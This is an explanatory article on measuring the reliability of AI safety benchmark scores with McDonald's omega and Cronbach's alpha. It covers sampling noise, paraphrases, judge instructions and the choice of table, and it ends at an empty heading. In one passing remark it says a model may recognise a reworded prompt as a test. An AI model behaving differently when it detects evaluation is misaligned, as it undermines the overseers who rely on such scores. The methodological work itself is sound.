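# McDonald's omega as a measure of run-to-run and paraphrase variance in AI safety evaluation scores

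## What a safety evaluation score is and why it varies

An AI safety evaluation tests how a language model behaves when someone asks it for help with something harmful or puts it in a situation where it could do damage. Most evaluations produce a single score, which developers, auditors and regulators use to compare models. That score changes when a tester repeats the test or rewords the questions. Psychologists found the same problem in their own tests more than a century ago, and over time they developed a family of coefficients to describe it. One of these, McDonald's omega, estimates the share of the variance in a set of scores that the repeated measurements have in common.

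*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a typical evaluation. Its 400 items (an item is one test question or request) are requests from HarmBench, a public collection that covers topics from chemical weapons to copyright infringement. Zhang sent each item to six models and collected one response from each. A judge then labelled each response harmful or not harmful. A judge can be a person, but this one was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4-6, following written instructions. A model's score is the share of its responses labelled harmful. Under the first version of the judge's instructions, DeepSeek V3 scored 15.3% and GPT-4.1 scored 3.9%.

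Developers publish numbers of the same kind, often inverted so that higher is better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an equivalent "safe completion rate" and notes that the evaluations "are subject to some variation". Language models do much of the judging here too. For GPT-5, OpenAI used "LLM-based grading models".

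### Where the score moves while the model stays the same

*Reliability*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's *AI Measurement Science* (Stanford AIMS Lab, 2026), traces most of the variability in AI evaluation to the sampling of words, the wording of prompts, disagreement among judges, and the choice of items.

A language model writes a response one word (strictly, one word fragment) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software picks one, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At a temperature of 1, the software draws from the probabilities as they stand; lower values increasingly favour the likelier words, and at zero it always takes the likeliest. Above zero, the same request can produce a response that opens with a refusal one time and with step-by-step help the next, and the rest of the response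 builds on that opening. A run is one fresh response, or one full pass of the evaluation, from identical inputs and settings, and is a random draw in the statistical sense.

Suppose a model always refuses 300 of 400 items and has an independent 50% chance of complying with each of the other 100. It gives 50 harmful responses on average, a score of 12.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points between runs. The labels will differ between two runs on about 50 items, or one in eight, but the scores will usually be within three or four points of each other because most of the changes cancel. A second model that always complies with the same 50 items and always refuses the rest also scores 12.5%, so the score alone can't be used to distinguish the two models, even though the second doesn't vary between runs.

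How often a model's responses change between safety labels depends heavily on the setting. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) at four temperatures, using five random seeds (numbers that start the random number generator) at each. A judge labeled each response as refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 1.0, an average of 19.4% of requests received at least two different labels across the five seeds. Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, 18% to 28% did, depending on the model. Part of this variation comes from using three labels. With only two, the average over the four models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% if it counted as safe. The Stanford chapter describes sampling noise on binary items as "usually minimal", which probably holds better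 for multiple-choice questions than for free text that a judge reduces to safe or unsafe.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Larsen found that 7.8% of requests still changed label at temperature zero, and only 17.6% of requests to Qwen 2.5 produced byte-for-byte identical text on all five seeds. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a similar result from repeated runs on a fixed set of prompts, where between 12% and 58% of responses were identical. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts flipped, but the flips nearly cancelled out, so the headline measure moved by only 0.01 to 0.06. Responses vary because servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding difference can change a close choice between words, and the rest of the response then diverges.

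Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always take the likeliest word, hides its uncertainty without reducing it. A model that would comply 45% of the time at its normal setting can appear to refuse every time. Testers also can no longer always choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature a user sends.

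Scores also vary with the wording of the request. A paraphrase is a reworded prompt that should ask for the same thing. Paraphrases can give different scores even without any randomness. A model could refuse one version every time and answer another every time, and repeated runs on the first version would never reveal the difference. Messing cites work by Romanou and colleagues (2026) in which changes of input that preserve meaning explained nearly half of the variance in performance. That figure is for performance in general, so it is only a hint about refusals. The text around a request can matter at least as much as the request. Claude Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 99.53% on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message), and 94.67% without one. Adding a system prompt is not paraphrasing, because it gives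 the model safety instructions that the request doesn't contain. But without these conditions attached, a reader could easily think the two figures came from different models.

The score also depends on the items, because any set of requests is a sample from all those the tester might have used. In Larsen's data, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 45.9% of requests for copyrighted text but only 5.9% of all requests, so a tester could lower the model's unsafe rate considerably by leaving copyright out. OpenAI built its challenging prompts around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and says that the error rates do not represent average use. Items also change over time. Anthropic attributes differences in older models' scores between successive system cards to "routine evaluation updates".

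The judge may be the largest source of variation. Zhang kept the responses and the judge model fixed and wrote 12 versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across them. Versions that differed only in surface phrasing changed the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. The rate for GPT-4.1, whose responses were rarely borderline, varied by 2.1 points. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, split each of five safety benchmarks into its prompts and its scorer (the judge model with its instructions and scale) and ran every combination on 13 models. Changing the scorer produced a median standard deviation of 0.155 in a model's unsafe rate, and changing the prompts produced 0.099. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, but they treat the comparison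 as suggestive because the sample is small. In their most extreme case, the same responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts had an unsafe rate of 0.974 under that benchmark's own scorer and about 0.12 under JailbreakBench's.

Messing estimated how much each of these causes contributes to the variance of the average score on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Differences in strictness between three judge models accounted for 43.8%, differences among items within a hazard category for 20.8%, and disagreements between judges over particular items for 16.7%. Rewording the judge's instructions appears to contribute less than 0.5% on its own, which seems at odds with Zhang's result, since Zhang also reworded the judge's instructions. However, combinations of wording and judge accounted for a further 12.4%. A given rewording probably makes one judge stricter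 and another more lenient, so much of the effect disappears in an average over three judges but shows in full when there is only one. Neither study reworded the harmful requests, so neither shows how a model responds to paraphrased requests.

Sampling can also change a judge's labels. Larsen compared all four models using Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, at its default temperature of 1.0. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but for nine of those requests the judge did not give all five the same label. Some of the apparent variation in the model between runs therefore comes from the judge.

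### True score, error and reliability

Classical test theory, the oldest statistical theory of testing, handles all this with one equation:

X = T + E

X is the observed score. T is the true score, the average an object would get over infinitely many measurements of the same kind. E is the error, the difference between X and T. The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish. On a leaderboard the objects are models, but they can also be items or single responses.

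The "true" score is less absolute than its name suggests, because it depends on which repetitions count as "of the same kind". If a tester repeats only the runs, T is the model's average under one wording, one set of items and one judge, and it includes the effects of all three. If each repetition also uses a fresh paraphrase, T becomes an average over wordings, and the effect of any single wording moves into E. T changes even though the model doesn't, because the tester has decided which differences to count as error. Every reliability figure depends on that decision, even if nobody states it.

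The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and have no relation to true scores. The variances then add, Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E), and reliability is the share of the observed variance that is true variance:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

A ratio of 1 means that all the differences between observed scores reflect differences between true scores, and a ratio of 0 means that they are all noise. We can't observe the true score T, so we use omega or a related coefficient to estimate the ratio from how repeated measurements vary together.

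A reliable test gives consistent results, but those results can be consistently wrong. The Stanford chapter's example is a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. No reliability coefficient would detect this error, because adding two degrees to every reading leaves both variances in the formula unchanged. A judge that overstates every model's unsafe rate by ten points would also go undetected, and adding a second judge with the same bias would only make the result look better confirmed. Whether a score measures what its users take it to measure is a question of validity, which needs outside evidence, such as labels from human experts. Validity still depends on reliability, because scores that are mostly noise cannot be a valid measure of anything.

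The share of score variance that is due to noise is easily confused with the size of the noise in points. Reliability is one minus the noise share, so it depends on how much the models differ. Suppose the error in a model's unsafe rate has a standard deviation of 2 points. Among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100 / (100 + 4), or 0.96. Among close competitors whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, it is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5, even though the error on each model is the same. High reliability may therefore reflect a precise test or just a very mixed set of models. A regulator who wants to know whether one model's 5% might really be 8% needs the error in points.

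McDonald's omega estimates the share of variance in a summed score that is free of measurement error. It is calculated from a table with one row per object and one column per repeated measurement, and it assumes that a single common factor explains why the columns rise and fall together. When the columns are runs of identical prompts, the variation they do not share is run-to-run noise. When the columns are paraphrases with one run each, the unshared variation combines the effect of wording with run-to-run noise, and omega cannot separate the two by itself because it has a single error term. Averaging many runs of each paraphrase would reduce the noise but take more compute. Omega can therefore assess one source of variation at a time, provided that the columns differ only in that source, one factor connects them, and their errors are uncorrelated.

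## How McDonald's omega is computed and what it assumes

Omega comes from a model of how each score in the table arises. Suppose the rows are 200 items and the columns are harm ratings from three runs of one model. The one-factor model splits every score into a baseline, a common part and an error:

Xᵢⱼ = νⱼ + λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Xᵢⱼ is the score of object i in column j. The common factor θᵢ has the same value for object i in every column, and here it represents an item's general tendency to draw harmful responses. The baseline νⱼ is the average score in column j. The loading λⱼ is how many points scores in column j rise when the factor rises by one unit. The error εᵢⱼ is the remainder. θ is unobserved, so its units are arbitrary, and by convention it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

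If the columns are paraphrases, a wording that makes responses to every item more harmful has a high baseline, while one that sharply separates risky items from harmless ones has a high loading.

### Deriving the formula

The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter derives omega by adding up the columns, which gives each object a total score:

Xᵢ = Σνⱼ + (Σλⱼ)θᵢ + Σεᵢⱼ

The sum of the baselines is the same for every object. It moves all the totals up or down together and leaves the distances between them unchanged, so it adds nothing to their variance. The common part has variance (Σλⱼ)², because θ has variance 1. The errors add the sum of their own variances, ψⱼ. Omega is the common part's share of the whole:

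ω = (Σλⱼ)² / [(Σλⱼ)² + Σψⱼ]

The loadings are summed and then squared, but the errors partly cancel, so only their variances add. A sum of several noisy columns can therefore be much more reliable than any one of them.

Omega doesn't depend on the baselines, so it doesn't detect a paraphrase that raises every model's unsafe rate equally, or a judge that is uniformly harsh. Such a shift doesn't change the models' ranking, but it can push a model's unsafe rate over a fixed limit.

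The derivation assumes, among other things, that the errors are uncorrelated with the factor. Otherwise, the variance of the total would include an extra term for their covariance and would not split into true variance and error variance. Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares (2024), in *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective*, point out that this assumption holds automatically when the true score is the average over repeated measurements.

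The formula also needs errors that are uncorrelated from column to column. Otherwise the variance of the summed errors includes their covariances, ψⱼₖ, and the general formula is:

ω = (Σλⱼ)² / [(Σλⱼ)² + Σψⱼ + 2Σψⱼₖ]

The last sum counts each pair of columns once. Leaving out positive covariances usually makes omega too high.

Unidimensionality, the assumption of one common factor, makes it possible to find the loadings at all. Under the model, the covariance between columns j and k is exactly λⱼλₖ, so the observed covariances reveal the loadings. If something else also makes some of the columns rise and fall together, the fitted loadings absorb part of it and the numerator mixes two things. (A variant, omega hierarchical, counts only the general factor as true variance.)

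Omega doesn't need equal loadings, equal error variances or normally distributed scores, although some ways of estimating it do assume normality. *Reliability of Topic Modeling* (2024) treats repeated runs of a text-sorting program as the columns and gives a formula for omega with one set of loadings and no error covariances. That formula requires uncorrelated errors and unidimensionality, although the paper presents omega as part of a family of coefficients that require neither. More elaborate members of the family can relax those requirements by modelling the extra factors or covariances.

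### A worked example, with alpha alongside

For example, suppose three columns, each standardised to a variance of 1, have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Each loading is the column's correlation with the factor, and each error variance is one minus the squared loading, which gives 0.36, 0.51 and 0.64. The loadings sum to 2.1, which squared is 4.41, and the error variances sum to 1.51. Omega is therefore 4.41 / (4.41 + 1.51), or 0.745.

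Cronbach's alpha uses only the observed variances and covariances and needs no fitted model:

α = k/(k − 1) × (sum of covariances between different columns) / (variance of the total)

Here k is the number of columns, and the sum includes each pair twice. The three covariances are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, so alpha is 1.5 × 2.92 / 5.92, or 0.740.

The covariances between different columns leave out the variance that each column owes to the factor by itself, λⱼ². Alpha's multiplier, k/(k − 1), makes up for this by assuming that each λⱼ² equals the average covariance. This assumption is exactly right when all the loadings are equal. When they differ, the average of their products is smaller than the average of their squares, so alpha is too low. Baker (2026), in *Psychometric Tests*, cites McDonald's finding that the difference between omega and alpha is proportional to the variance of the loadings.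 It follows from the two formulas that this difference is k times the variance of the loadings (computed with k − 1 in the denominator), divided by the variance of the total.

| Loadings of three standardised columns | Omega | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.745 | 0.740 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.509 | 0.482 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.596 |

The gap between omega and Cronbach's alpha is negligible unless one column of scores behaves very differently from the others. Runs with identical prompts and settings are interchangeable, so their true loadings are equal and the two coefficients estimate the same quantity. Paraphrases can have unequal loadings, because a model may misread one of them or recognise it as a test.

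### Omega describes the total, not a single column

Omega is the reliability of the sum of the columns. It is also the reliability of their average, because dividing every total by the number of columns does not change reliability. Omega therefore depends on how many columns there are. If every loading is 0.7, one column has a reliability of 0.49, and omega is 0.74 for three columns, 0.85 for six and 0.92 for twelve. If a tester calculates omega from twelve runs but publishes scores from a single run, the 0.92 does not apply to those scores, although a standard formula converts between numbers of runs.

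Omega rises with the number of items, just as alpha does. In the formula, if the columns are equal, the numerator grows with the square of their number, while the error grows only in proportion to it. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) is therefore wrong to recommend omega as a measure that is "unaffected by number of items on a test".

Adding columns raises omega only if they load strongly enough on the factor. The two good columns in the last row of the table have an omega of 0.895 alone. The third, with a loading of 0.1, adds almost a full unit of error variance and lowers omega to 0.725. A weighted total would avoid this by giving the noisy column little weight. In an example from Liu and colleagues with loadings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the plain sum has a reliability of 0.51 and the best weighted sum 0.58. Baker proves that such weighting never lowers reliability when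 the model is correct.

In practice the weights are estimates. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* compares plain sums with model-based scores in simulated yes/no data, where in many cases the plain sum followed the underlying factor more closely. Safety evaluations nearly always report plain averages, and omega describes those averages.

### Estimating the loadings

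With exactly three columns, the loadings can be calculated directly from the correlations. In the worked example, the first squared loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Calculating the three loadings uses all three correlations, which leaves none to test whether one factor is enough. With two columns, there is only one correlation for two loadings, so the tester has to assume that the loadings are equal.

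With four or more columns there are more correlations than loadings, and in real data no set of loadings reproduces all the correlations exactly, so the software has to find an approximate fit. Least squares minimises the squared differences between the observed correlations and those the model implies. Maximum likelihood chooses the loadings that make the data most probable, usually assuming normal distributions. In large samples the two methods give nearly the same estimates if the one-factor model is right, but can give very different ones if it is wrong.

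Suppose there are six paraphrases, three direct requests and three set in a story, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. Least squares gives all six a loading of 0.55, for an omega of 0.72. Maximum likelihood gives one group loadings of 0.77 and the other 0.18, for an omega of 0.66. Both figures divide by the total variance implied by the fitted model. Dividing the maximum-likelihood numerator by the observed variance instead gives 0.54. An omega reported without its estimation method and denominator is therefore ambiguous, since the same data can give 0.72 or 0.54. Alpha is also 0.72 here, but it would be the same if all the correlations were 0.3, so it does not reveal the two groups.

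Baker applied maximum likelihood to seven real questionnaires and found the same problem. A one-factor model fitted significantly worse than a two-factor model in five of the seven, including every questionnaire with 14 or more questions. In an airline satisfaction survey with 129,880 respondents, alpha was 0.772, omega was 0.725, and the reliability from a two-factor model was 0.628. Under a one-factor model with uncorrelated errors, alpha can exceed omega only through sampling error, which is small in a sample of that size. An alpha well above omega is therefore a simple sign that the model is wrong.

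Omega also needs a reasonable number of rows. In Baker's simulations with 100 rows, four columns and a true reliability of 0.7, the estimates had almost no bias but a standard error of 0.06. A happiness survey with 143 respondents had an omega of 0.62 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.71. Leaderboards that compare six or a dozen models have far fewer rows than either. Baker also gives a shortcut that requires no model fitting, which adds an estimate of the variance of the loadings to alpha's numerator. In the same simulations this version averaged 0.69, compared with 0.61 for ordinary alpha. The loadings in those simulations varied a good deal, so the improvement would be smaller for columns with similar loadings.

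### Yes/no and ordered labels

Many safety judges return a label, such as harmful or not harmful, instead of a rating. The one-factor model assumes a linear relationship between the factor and the score, but the probability of a harmful label must stay between 0 and 1, so the real relationship is an S-shaped curve. The Stanford chapter treats the linear model as an approximation for labels. It also describes an alternative, the threshold model, which assumes a continuous tendency behind each label. A response is labeled harmful when this tendency passes a certain point. Three ordered labels, such as refusal, partial help and compliance, need two such points.

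The threshold model gives two reliabilities, one for the sum of the underlying tendencies and one for the number of harmful labels. Suppose that the tendencies behind three yes/no columns have the loadings from the worked example, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and that half the responses in each column count as harmful. The sum of the tendencies has an omega of 0.745, but testers observe only the labels. Reducing each tendency to a label loses information, which lowers the correlations between columns from 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42 to 0.38, 0.32 and 0.28. The reliability of the number of harmful labels is therefore only 0.60.

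Software that estimates the correlations between the tendencies and puts the resulting loadings into the standard formula gives the higher figure. Omega for categorical data, properly calculated, also converts the result back to the labels. Liu and colleagues do the equivalent calculation for three yes/no columns with S-shaped curves of differing steepness and get 0.50 for the sum. In the example above, ordinary omega calculated directly from the zeros and ones also gives 0.60, so the straight line works well when the labels are evenly split. It is less trustworthy when some columns have many harmful labels and others have few. If harmful labels are rare in every column, as they are for most current models, the reliability of the count falls further, even if the underlying tendencies are the same.

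### Where omega came from, and the dispute over alpha

Roderick McDonald published a close relative of omega in 1970, as a step in a mathematical argument in the appendix to a paper on factor analysis. Karl Jöreskog analysed the modern quantity in 1971, apparently without knowing of McDonald's version, in a paper on "congeneric" tests, which measure the same factor with different loadings. McDonald's 1970 formula divides by the observed variance of the total, while the modern one divides by the variance that the model implies. In the six-paraphrase example, the two formulas give 0.54 and 0.66. The name "omega" spread through McDonald's later work, especially his textbook *Test Theory* (1999). The coefficient is also called composite reliability, construct reliability and congeneric reliability.

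Alpha was widely used by then. Lee Cronbach had named it in 1951, although others had published equivalent formulas before him, and his paper had more than 51,000 citations by 2021. McNeish (2017), in *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We'll Take It From Here*, argued that psychologists should stop using alpha because its assumptions are unrealistic and violating them often makes a test look less reliable than it is. He recommended omega, among other alternatives. Savalei and Reise (2019), in *Don't Forget the Model in Your Model-based Reliability Coefficients*, replied that researchers who use such coefficients should pay attention to the model behind them. The six-paraphrase example shows why, since any fault in the factor model carries over to omega. *Your Coefficient Alpha Is Probably Wrong, but Which Coefficient Omega Is Right?* is a tutorial for researchers who accept the case against alpha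 and need to choose among several omegas, each for a different factor model.

Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) give the fullest defence of alpha in *Part II*. They agree that alpha equals reliability only under restrictive conditions. But it is a proven lower bound on reliability under classical test theory, and they think a coefficient that errs slightly low is useful when authors and publishers want high numbers. They add that no model fits real data perfectly, so anyone who rejects alpha because loadings are never exactly equal would have to reject omega too. *A tutorial on Bayesian single-test reliability analysis with JASP* also says that alpha is usually only slightly below reliability when one factor is enough.

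Critics also object that correlated errors can push alpha above the true reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt answer that errors in classical test theory are uncorrelated by definition, and that anything the columns share, wanted or not, belongs to the true score. Under that definition, alpha remains a lower bound on reliability. But if a tester considers some of what the columns share to be error, alpha can still be too high for her purposes, and so can omega unless she models that shared part explicitly.

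More importantly, they point out that the two sides may be measuring different things. They imagine a score that adds up shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The three have almost nothing in common, so alpha and the share of variance due to a common factor are both close to zero. Yet measuring the same people again would give nearly the same totals, so the score is highly repeatable. Omega estimates the common factor's share of the variance, so it counts anything peculiar to one column as error, even if that never changes.

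Safety evaluations can easily produce such data. For example, some models might always refuse a request in plain wording and always comply when it appears in a story, while others do the opposite. With the two wordings as columns, neither alpha nor omega would show anything in common between them, although rerunning the same test would reproduce every score exactly. The low reliability estimate would be correct for consistency across paraphrases but badly wrong for consistency across reruns, and switching from alpha to omega would not fix the error.

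Most of the dispute is irrelevant when the columns are runs. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a commentary on a checklist for analysing questionnaires, traces alpha to an argument that uses no factor model and requires only that the columns be interchangeable and representative of the measurements the tester might have made. New runs from identical settings meet that condition almost by construction, but a few hand-written paraphrases may not. Cronbach himself eventually recommended neither coefficient. In a 2004 article, he and Richard Shavelson encouraged researchers to use generalizability theory, which estimates a separate variance for each source of error.

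## Choosing what the coefficient compares

Before calculating any of these coefficients, the tester has to decide which objects being measured form the table's rows and which repeated measurements form its columns. The same responses can be arranged into several tables, and omega can be high for one and low for another.

| Rows | Columns | Question | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's items | Runs | Do the same items draw harmful responses when the tester reruns them? | Run-to-run noise on single items |
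| One model's items | Paraphrases, one run each | Do the same items draw harmful responses when the tester rewords them? | Wording effects that differ between items, plus run-to-run noise |
| Models | Items | Would other items of the same kind separate the models in the same way? | Each model's quirks on particular items, plus run-to-run noise |
| Models | Whole repeats of the benchmark | Would a rerun reproduce the differences between the models' scores? | Run-to-run noise in the whole score |
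| Models | Whole repeats, reworded each time | Would a reworded benchmark reproduce those differences? | Wording effects that differ between models, plus run-to-run noise |

When the rows are one model's items, a high omega means that some items consistently draw more harmful responses than others. This helps testers find the model's weak spots. It does not show whether the model is safer than its competitors, because the table contains data from only one model.

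The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter derives omega from the models-by-items table, the usual layout for questionnaires. In this layout, anything peculiar to one model on one item counts as error, even if it never changes. The chapter's example is a model that has memorised a particular question. With only one response per model and item, such a quirk can't be distinguished from chance variation, so this omega can be low even if every model gives the same answers on every run. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) similarly distinguishes consistency across different questions from consistency across rewordings of one question, and treats the two as complementary.

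The most direct way to measure how much of the variance in benchmark scores comes from rerunning the test is a table with models as rows and full repeats of the benchmark as columns. Each cell holds a complete benchmark score, which is what developers publish. The correlation between two repeats estimates the reliability of a single pass, and one minus that correlation is the share of variance due to runs. If the tester also rewords the benchmark for each repeat, that share includes paraphrase variance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) uses the traditional names for these two checks, test–retest reliability for runs and parallel-forms reliability for paraphrases. Both also pick up anything else that changes between repeats, so if a provider silently updates a model between two passes, the change looks like run-to-run variance.

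The choice of table can change the coefficient greatly. The hypothetical model from earlier always refuses 300 of 400 items and complies half the time with each of the other 100. In an items-by-runs table, the true scores are 0 for the 300 items and 0.5 for the 100, with a variance of 0.047. The noise variance is 0.25 on each of the 100 uncertain items and zero on the rest, or 0.0625 on average. A single run therefore has a reliability of 0.047 / (0.047 + 0.0625), or 0.43.

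Suppose this model is one row in a models-by-repeats table, and the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The model's score has a standard deviation of only 1.25 points between runs, because most of the changes cancel. If the other models are about as noisy, the reliability of a single pass is 100 / (100 + 1.56), or 0.98. Less than 2% of the variance in benchmark scores is then noise, although a reader who saw only the 0.43 might conclude that more than half is.

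### Whatever every column shares counts as signal

In all of these tables, whatever every column shares counts as signal. Omega and alpha estimate the true variance from how the columns vary together, regardless of the cause.

For runs under a single wording, the score of item i in run j has three parts:

Xᵢⱼ = Tᵢ + Wᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Item i's score on run j is Tᵢ + Wᵢ + εᵢⱼ, where Tᵢ is the item's average over all the wordings the tester might have used, Wᵢ is the amount that this particular wording adds or subtracts for item i, and εᵢⱼ is run-to-run noise. A rerun changes only the noise. If the three parts are unrelated, the covariance between two runs is Var(T) + Var(W), so the effect of the wording is counted in omega's numerator along with the true differences between items.

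Suppose that the variances of T, W and ε are 6, 2 and 2. Ten runs of one wording have an omega of 8 / (8 + 0.2), or 0.98. But only 6 / 8.2, or 73%, of the variance in their average comes from differences that would persist if the wording changed, and more runs could not raise that share above 75%. Ten paraphrases with one run each use the same number of responses. Their omega is lower, at 6 / (6 + 0.4), or 0.94, but their average is more informative because all of that 94% comes from differences that would persist.

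The rule covers every condition that stays fixed across the columns, including the judge, the system prompt and the answer format. For example, in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models and found that many lean towards one end of the answer scale whatever the statement. Five of the 56 gave the same number for all 300 statements of a personality inventory.

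If agreeing with every statement indicates more of the same trait, a bias towards or against agreement raises or lowers all the columns together and looks like a trait. To separate the two, a questionnaire needs reverse-keyed statements, where agreement indicates less of the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" can be paired with the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool". A neurotic respondent agrees with the first and rejects the second, but a respondent with a bias towards agreement agrees with both.

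If reversed statements are rescored as usual and trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance between two statements is the trait variance plus the bias variance when they are keyed the same way, and minus the bias variance when they are keyed in opposite ways. The bias therefore largely cancels out of the average covariance in a balanced questionnaire.

Meyer and colleagues correlated average answers to the two kinds of statement on the personality inventory. The correlation should be negative when people respond to the content, and among 20,993 people it ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across traits. Among the models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Across all 29 scales and tasks, the share of items that set trait and bias against each other almost entirely predicted how reliable a scale appeared.

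A safety benchmark that contains only harmful requests probably has the same weakness. A general tendency to refuse and an ability to recognise harm both lower the unsafe rate on every item, so omega includes both as signal. Harmless requests that sound dangerous could serve as reverse-keyed items, because refusing them is the wrong response.

### When the prompts are the rows

A tester can also use prompt variants of one model as the rows. The variance caused by the prompts, which counts as error in a paraphrase table, then counts as signal.

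The best-known example is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, in which Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave personality tests to 18 models. They needed many respondents to analyse one model at a time, so they created them by varying the prompt. Each prompt combined one of 50 short self-descriptions, containing lines such as "I like to remodel homes", one of five ways of introducing a statement, and one of five ways of presenting the answer options. Each model answered every statement under all 1,250 combinations. The combinations were the rows, and the statements belonging to one trait were the columns.

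By this measure, GPT-4o had an omega of 0.98 on four of the five traits in the main inventory and 0.96 on the fifth, openness. The model is the same in every row, so all the differences between rows come from the prompts. Omega is high when a prompt that makes the model agree with one extraverted statement also makes it agree with the others. High values therefore don't show that GPT-4o has a very stable personality. A model with exactly the same personality under every prompt would have no variance between rows, and its omega would be undefined.

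The comparison between models fits this interpretation. Llama 2 70B, which was not trained to follow instructions, had an omega below 0.5 on every trait, while the chat version, which was, scored between 0.86 and 0.94. A model that follows instructions well is better at playing the character in the prompt. Omega does give some evidence of robustness, since it would fall if a new answer format changed the responses to different statements in unrelated ways. But it gives no information about run-to-run noise. There was none, because the software compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of sampling a response.

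The published omega values also need care, because they cannot have come from the formula printed in the paper. That formula contains no loadings, and it divides by zero because it includes the correlation between the total score and a standardised version of the same total, which is always 1. For PaLM 62B, another model without instruction training, the paper reports an omega of 1.00 on all five traits, while alpha ranges from −0.55 to 0.67. This can happen if one factor explains nearly all the variance but raises some columns and lowers others, as a bias towards one end of the scale would do after rescoring. The paper required alpha, omega and a third coefficient all to reach 0.70, so PaLM 62B failed despite its perfect omega.

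Serapio-García told St John's College, Cambridge, that the method is "a framework to validate a given AI evaluation" (*‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*). For a safety evaluation, it could show whether a change of persona makes a model more dangerous across all items together, but not how much a paraphrase or a rerun changes the model's score.

Prompt variance can also enter the signal less visibly, when each row is a model paired with a prompt configuration. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied how well benchmarks of general response quality can separate 42 such "systems", made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Differences between configurations of the same model made up 55.7% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and 26.1% on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. When Anand used the same responses and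 judges' scores but counted only differences between models as signal, the highest reliability that a single judge could reach on MT-Bench, even with unlimited items, fell from 0.60 to 0.40.

### Repetitions are not new models

Omega needs a reasonable number of rows, and most safety comparisons include few models. One way to get more rows is to run each model several times and give every repetition its own row. For *AuAu*, a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) collected ten repetitions from each of 17 models, so stacking them would produce 170 rows.

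But the table would still contain only 17 models. The ten rows from one model share a true score and the same item-specific tendencies, so they differ only by run-to-run noise. An eleventh repetition would add information about that noise, but almost none about how models differ.

The loss can be calculated. Suppose there are m models with r repetitions each, and that two repetitions of the same model have a correlation of ρ. For normally distributed scores, an estimate of variance from the stacked rows is about as precise as one from this number of independent rows:

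n = mr / (1 + (r − 1)ρ²)

With 17 models, ten repetitions and a correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size n is 170 / 8.29, or about 21. Software that assumes 170 independent rows would make the confidence interval nearly three times too narrow. The extra rows add less information when the models are more consistent from run to run.

Stacking may hardly change the coefficient. For one of the item sets, Anand added 23 repeat samples of existing systems to a panel of 36 and treated them as separate systems. The highest reliability for a single judge was 0.746 with the repeats and 0.735 without them. The coefficient can change more if all the responses in a repetition have something in common. If a model answers all the items in one long conversation, for example, an unusual early response may influence every later one. All the columns in that row then share its effect, which counts as signal.

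Lin calls the mistake pseudoreplication, a term from experimental biology for treating repeated measurements of one subject as if they came from several subjects. The independent unit is the model when comparing models, the prompt condition when studying how prompts affect one model, and the run or session when testing repeated runs. The simplest remedy is to average the repetitions and keep one row per model. Averaging ten repetitions makes each row more precise, but the resulting omega describes ten-run averages, not single runs. Lin also discusses multilevel models, which keep the individual responses but need about 20 or more AI models for stable variance estimates. With fewer than five AI models, Lin recommends treating the results as a description of those models only.

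The 1,250 rows in the personality study have a similar problem, because each self-description appears in 25 of them. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues recognised this and judged conventional factor analysis inappropriate for checking the test's structure, partly because duplicating the personas had not created enough random variation between individuals. Omega comes from a factor model, so the same objection applies to it.

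### Reliability depends on how much the rows differ

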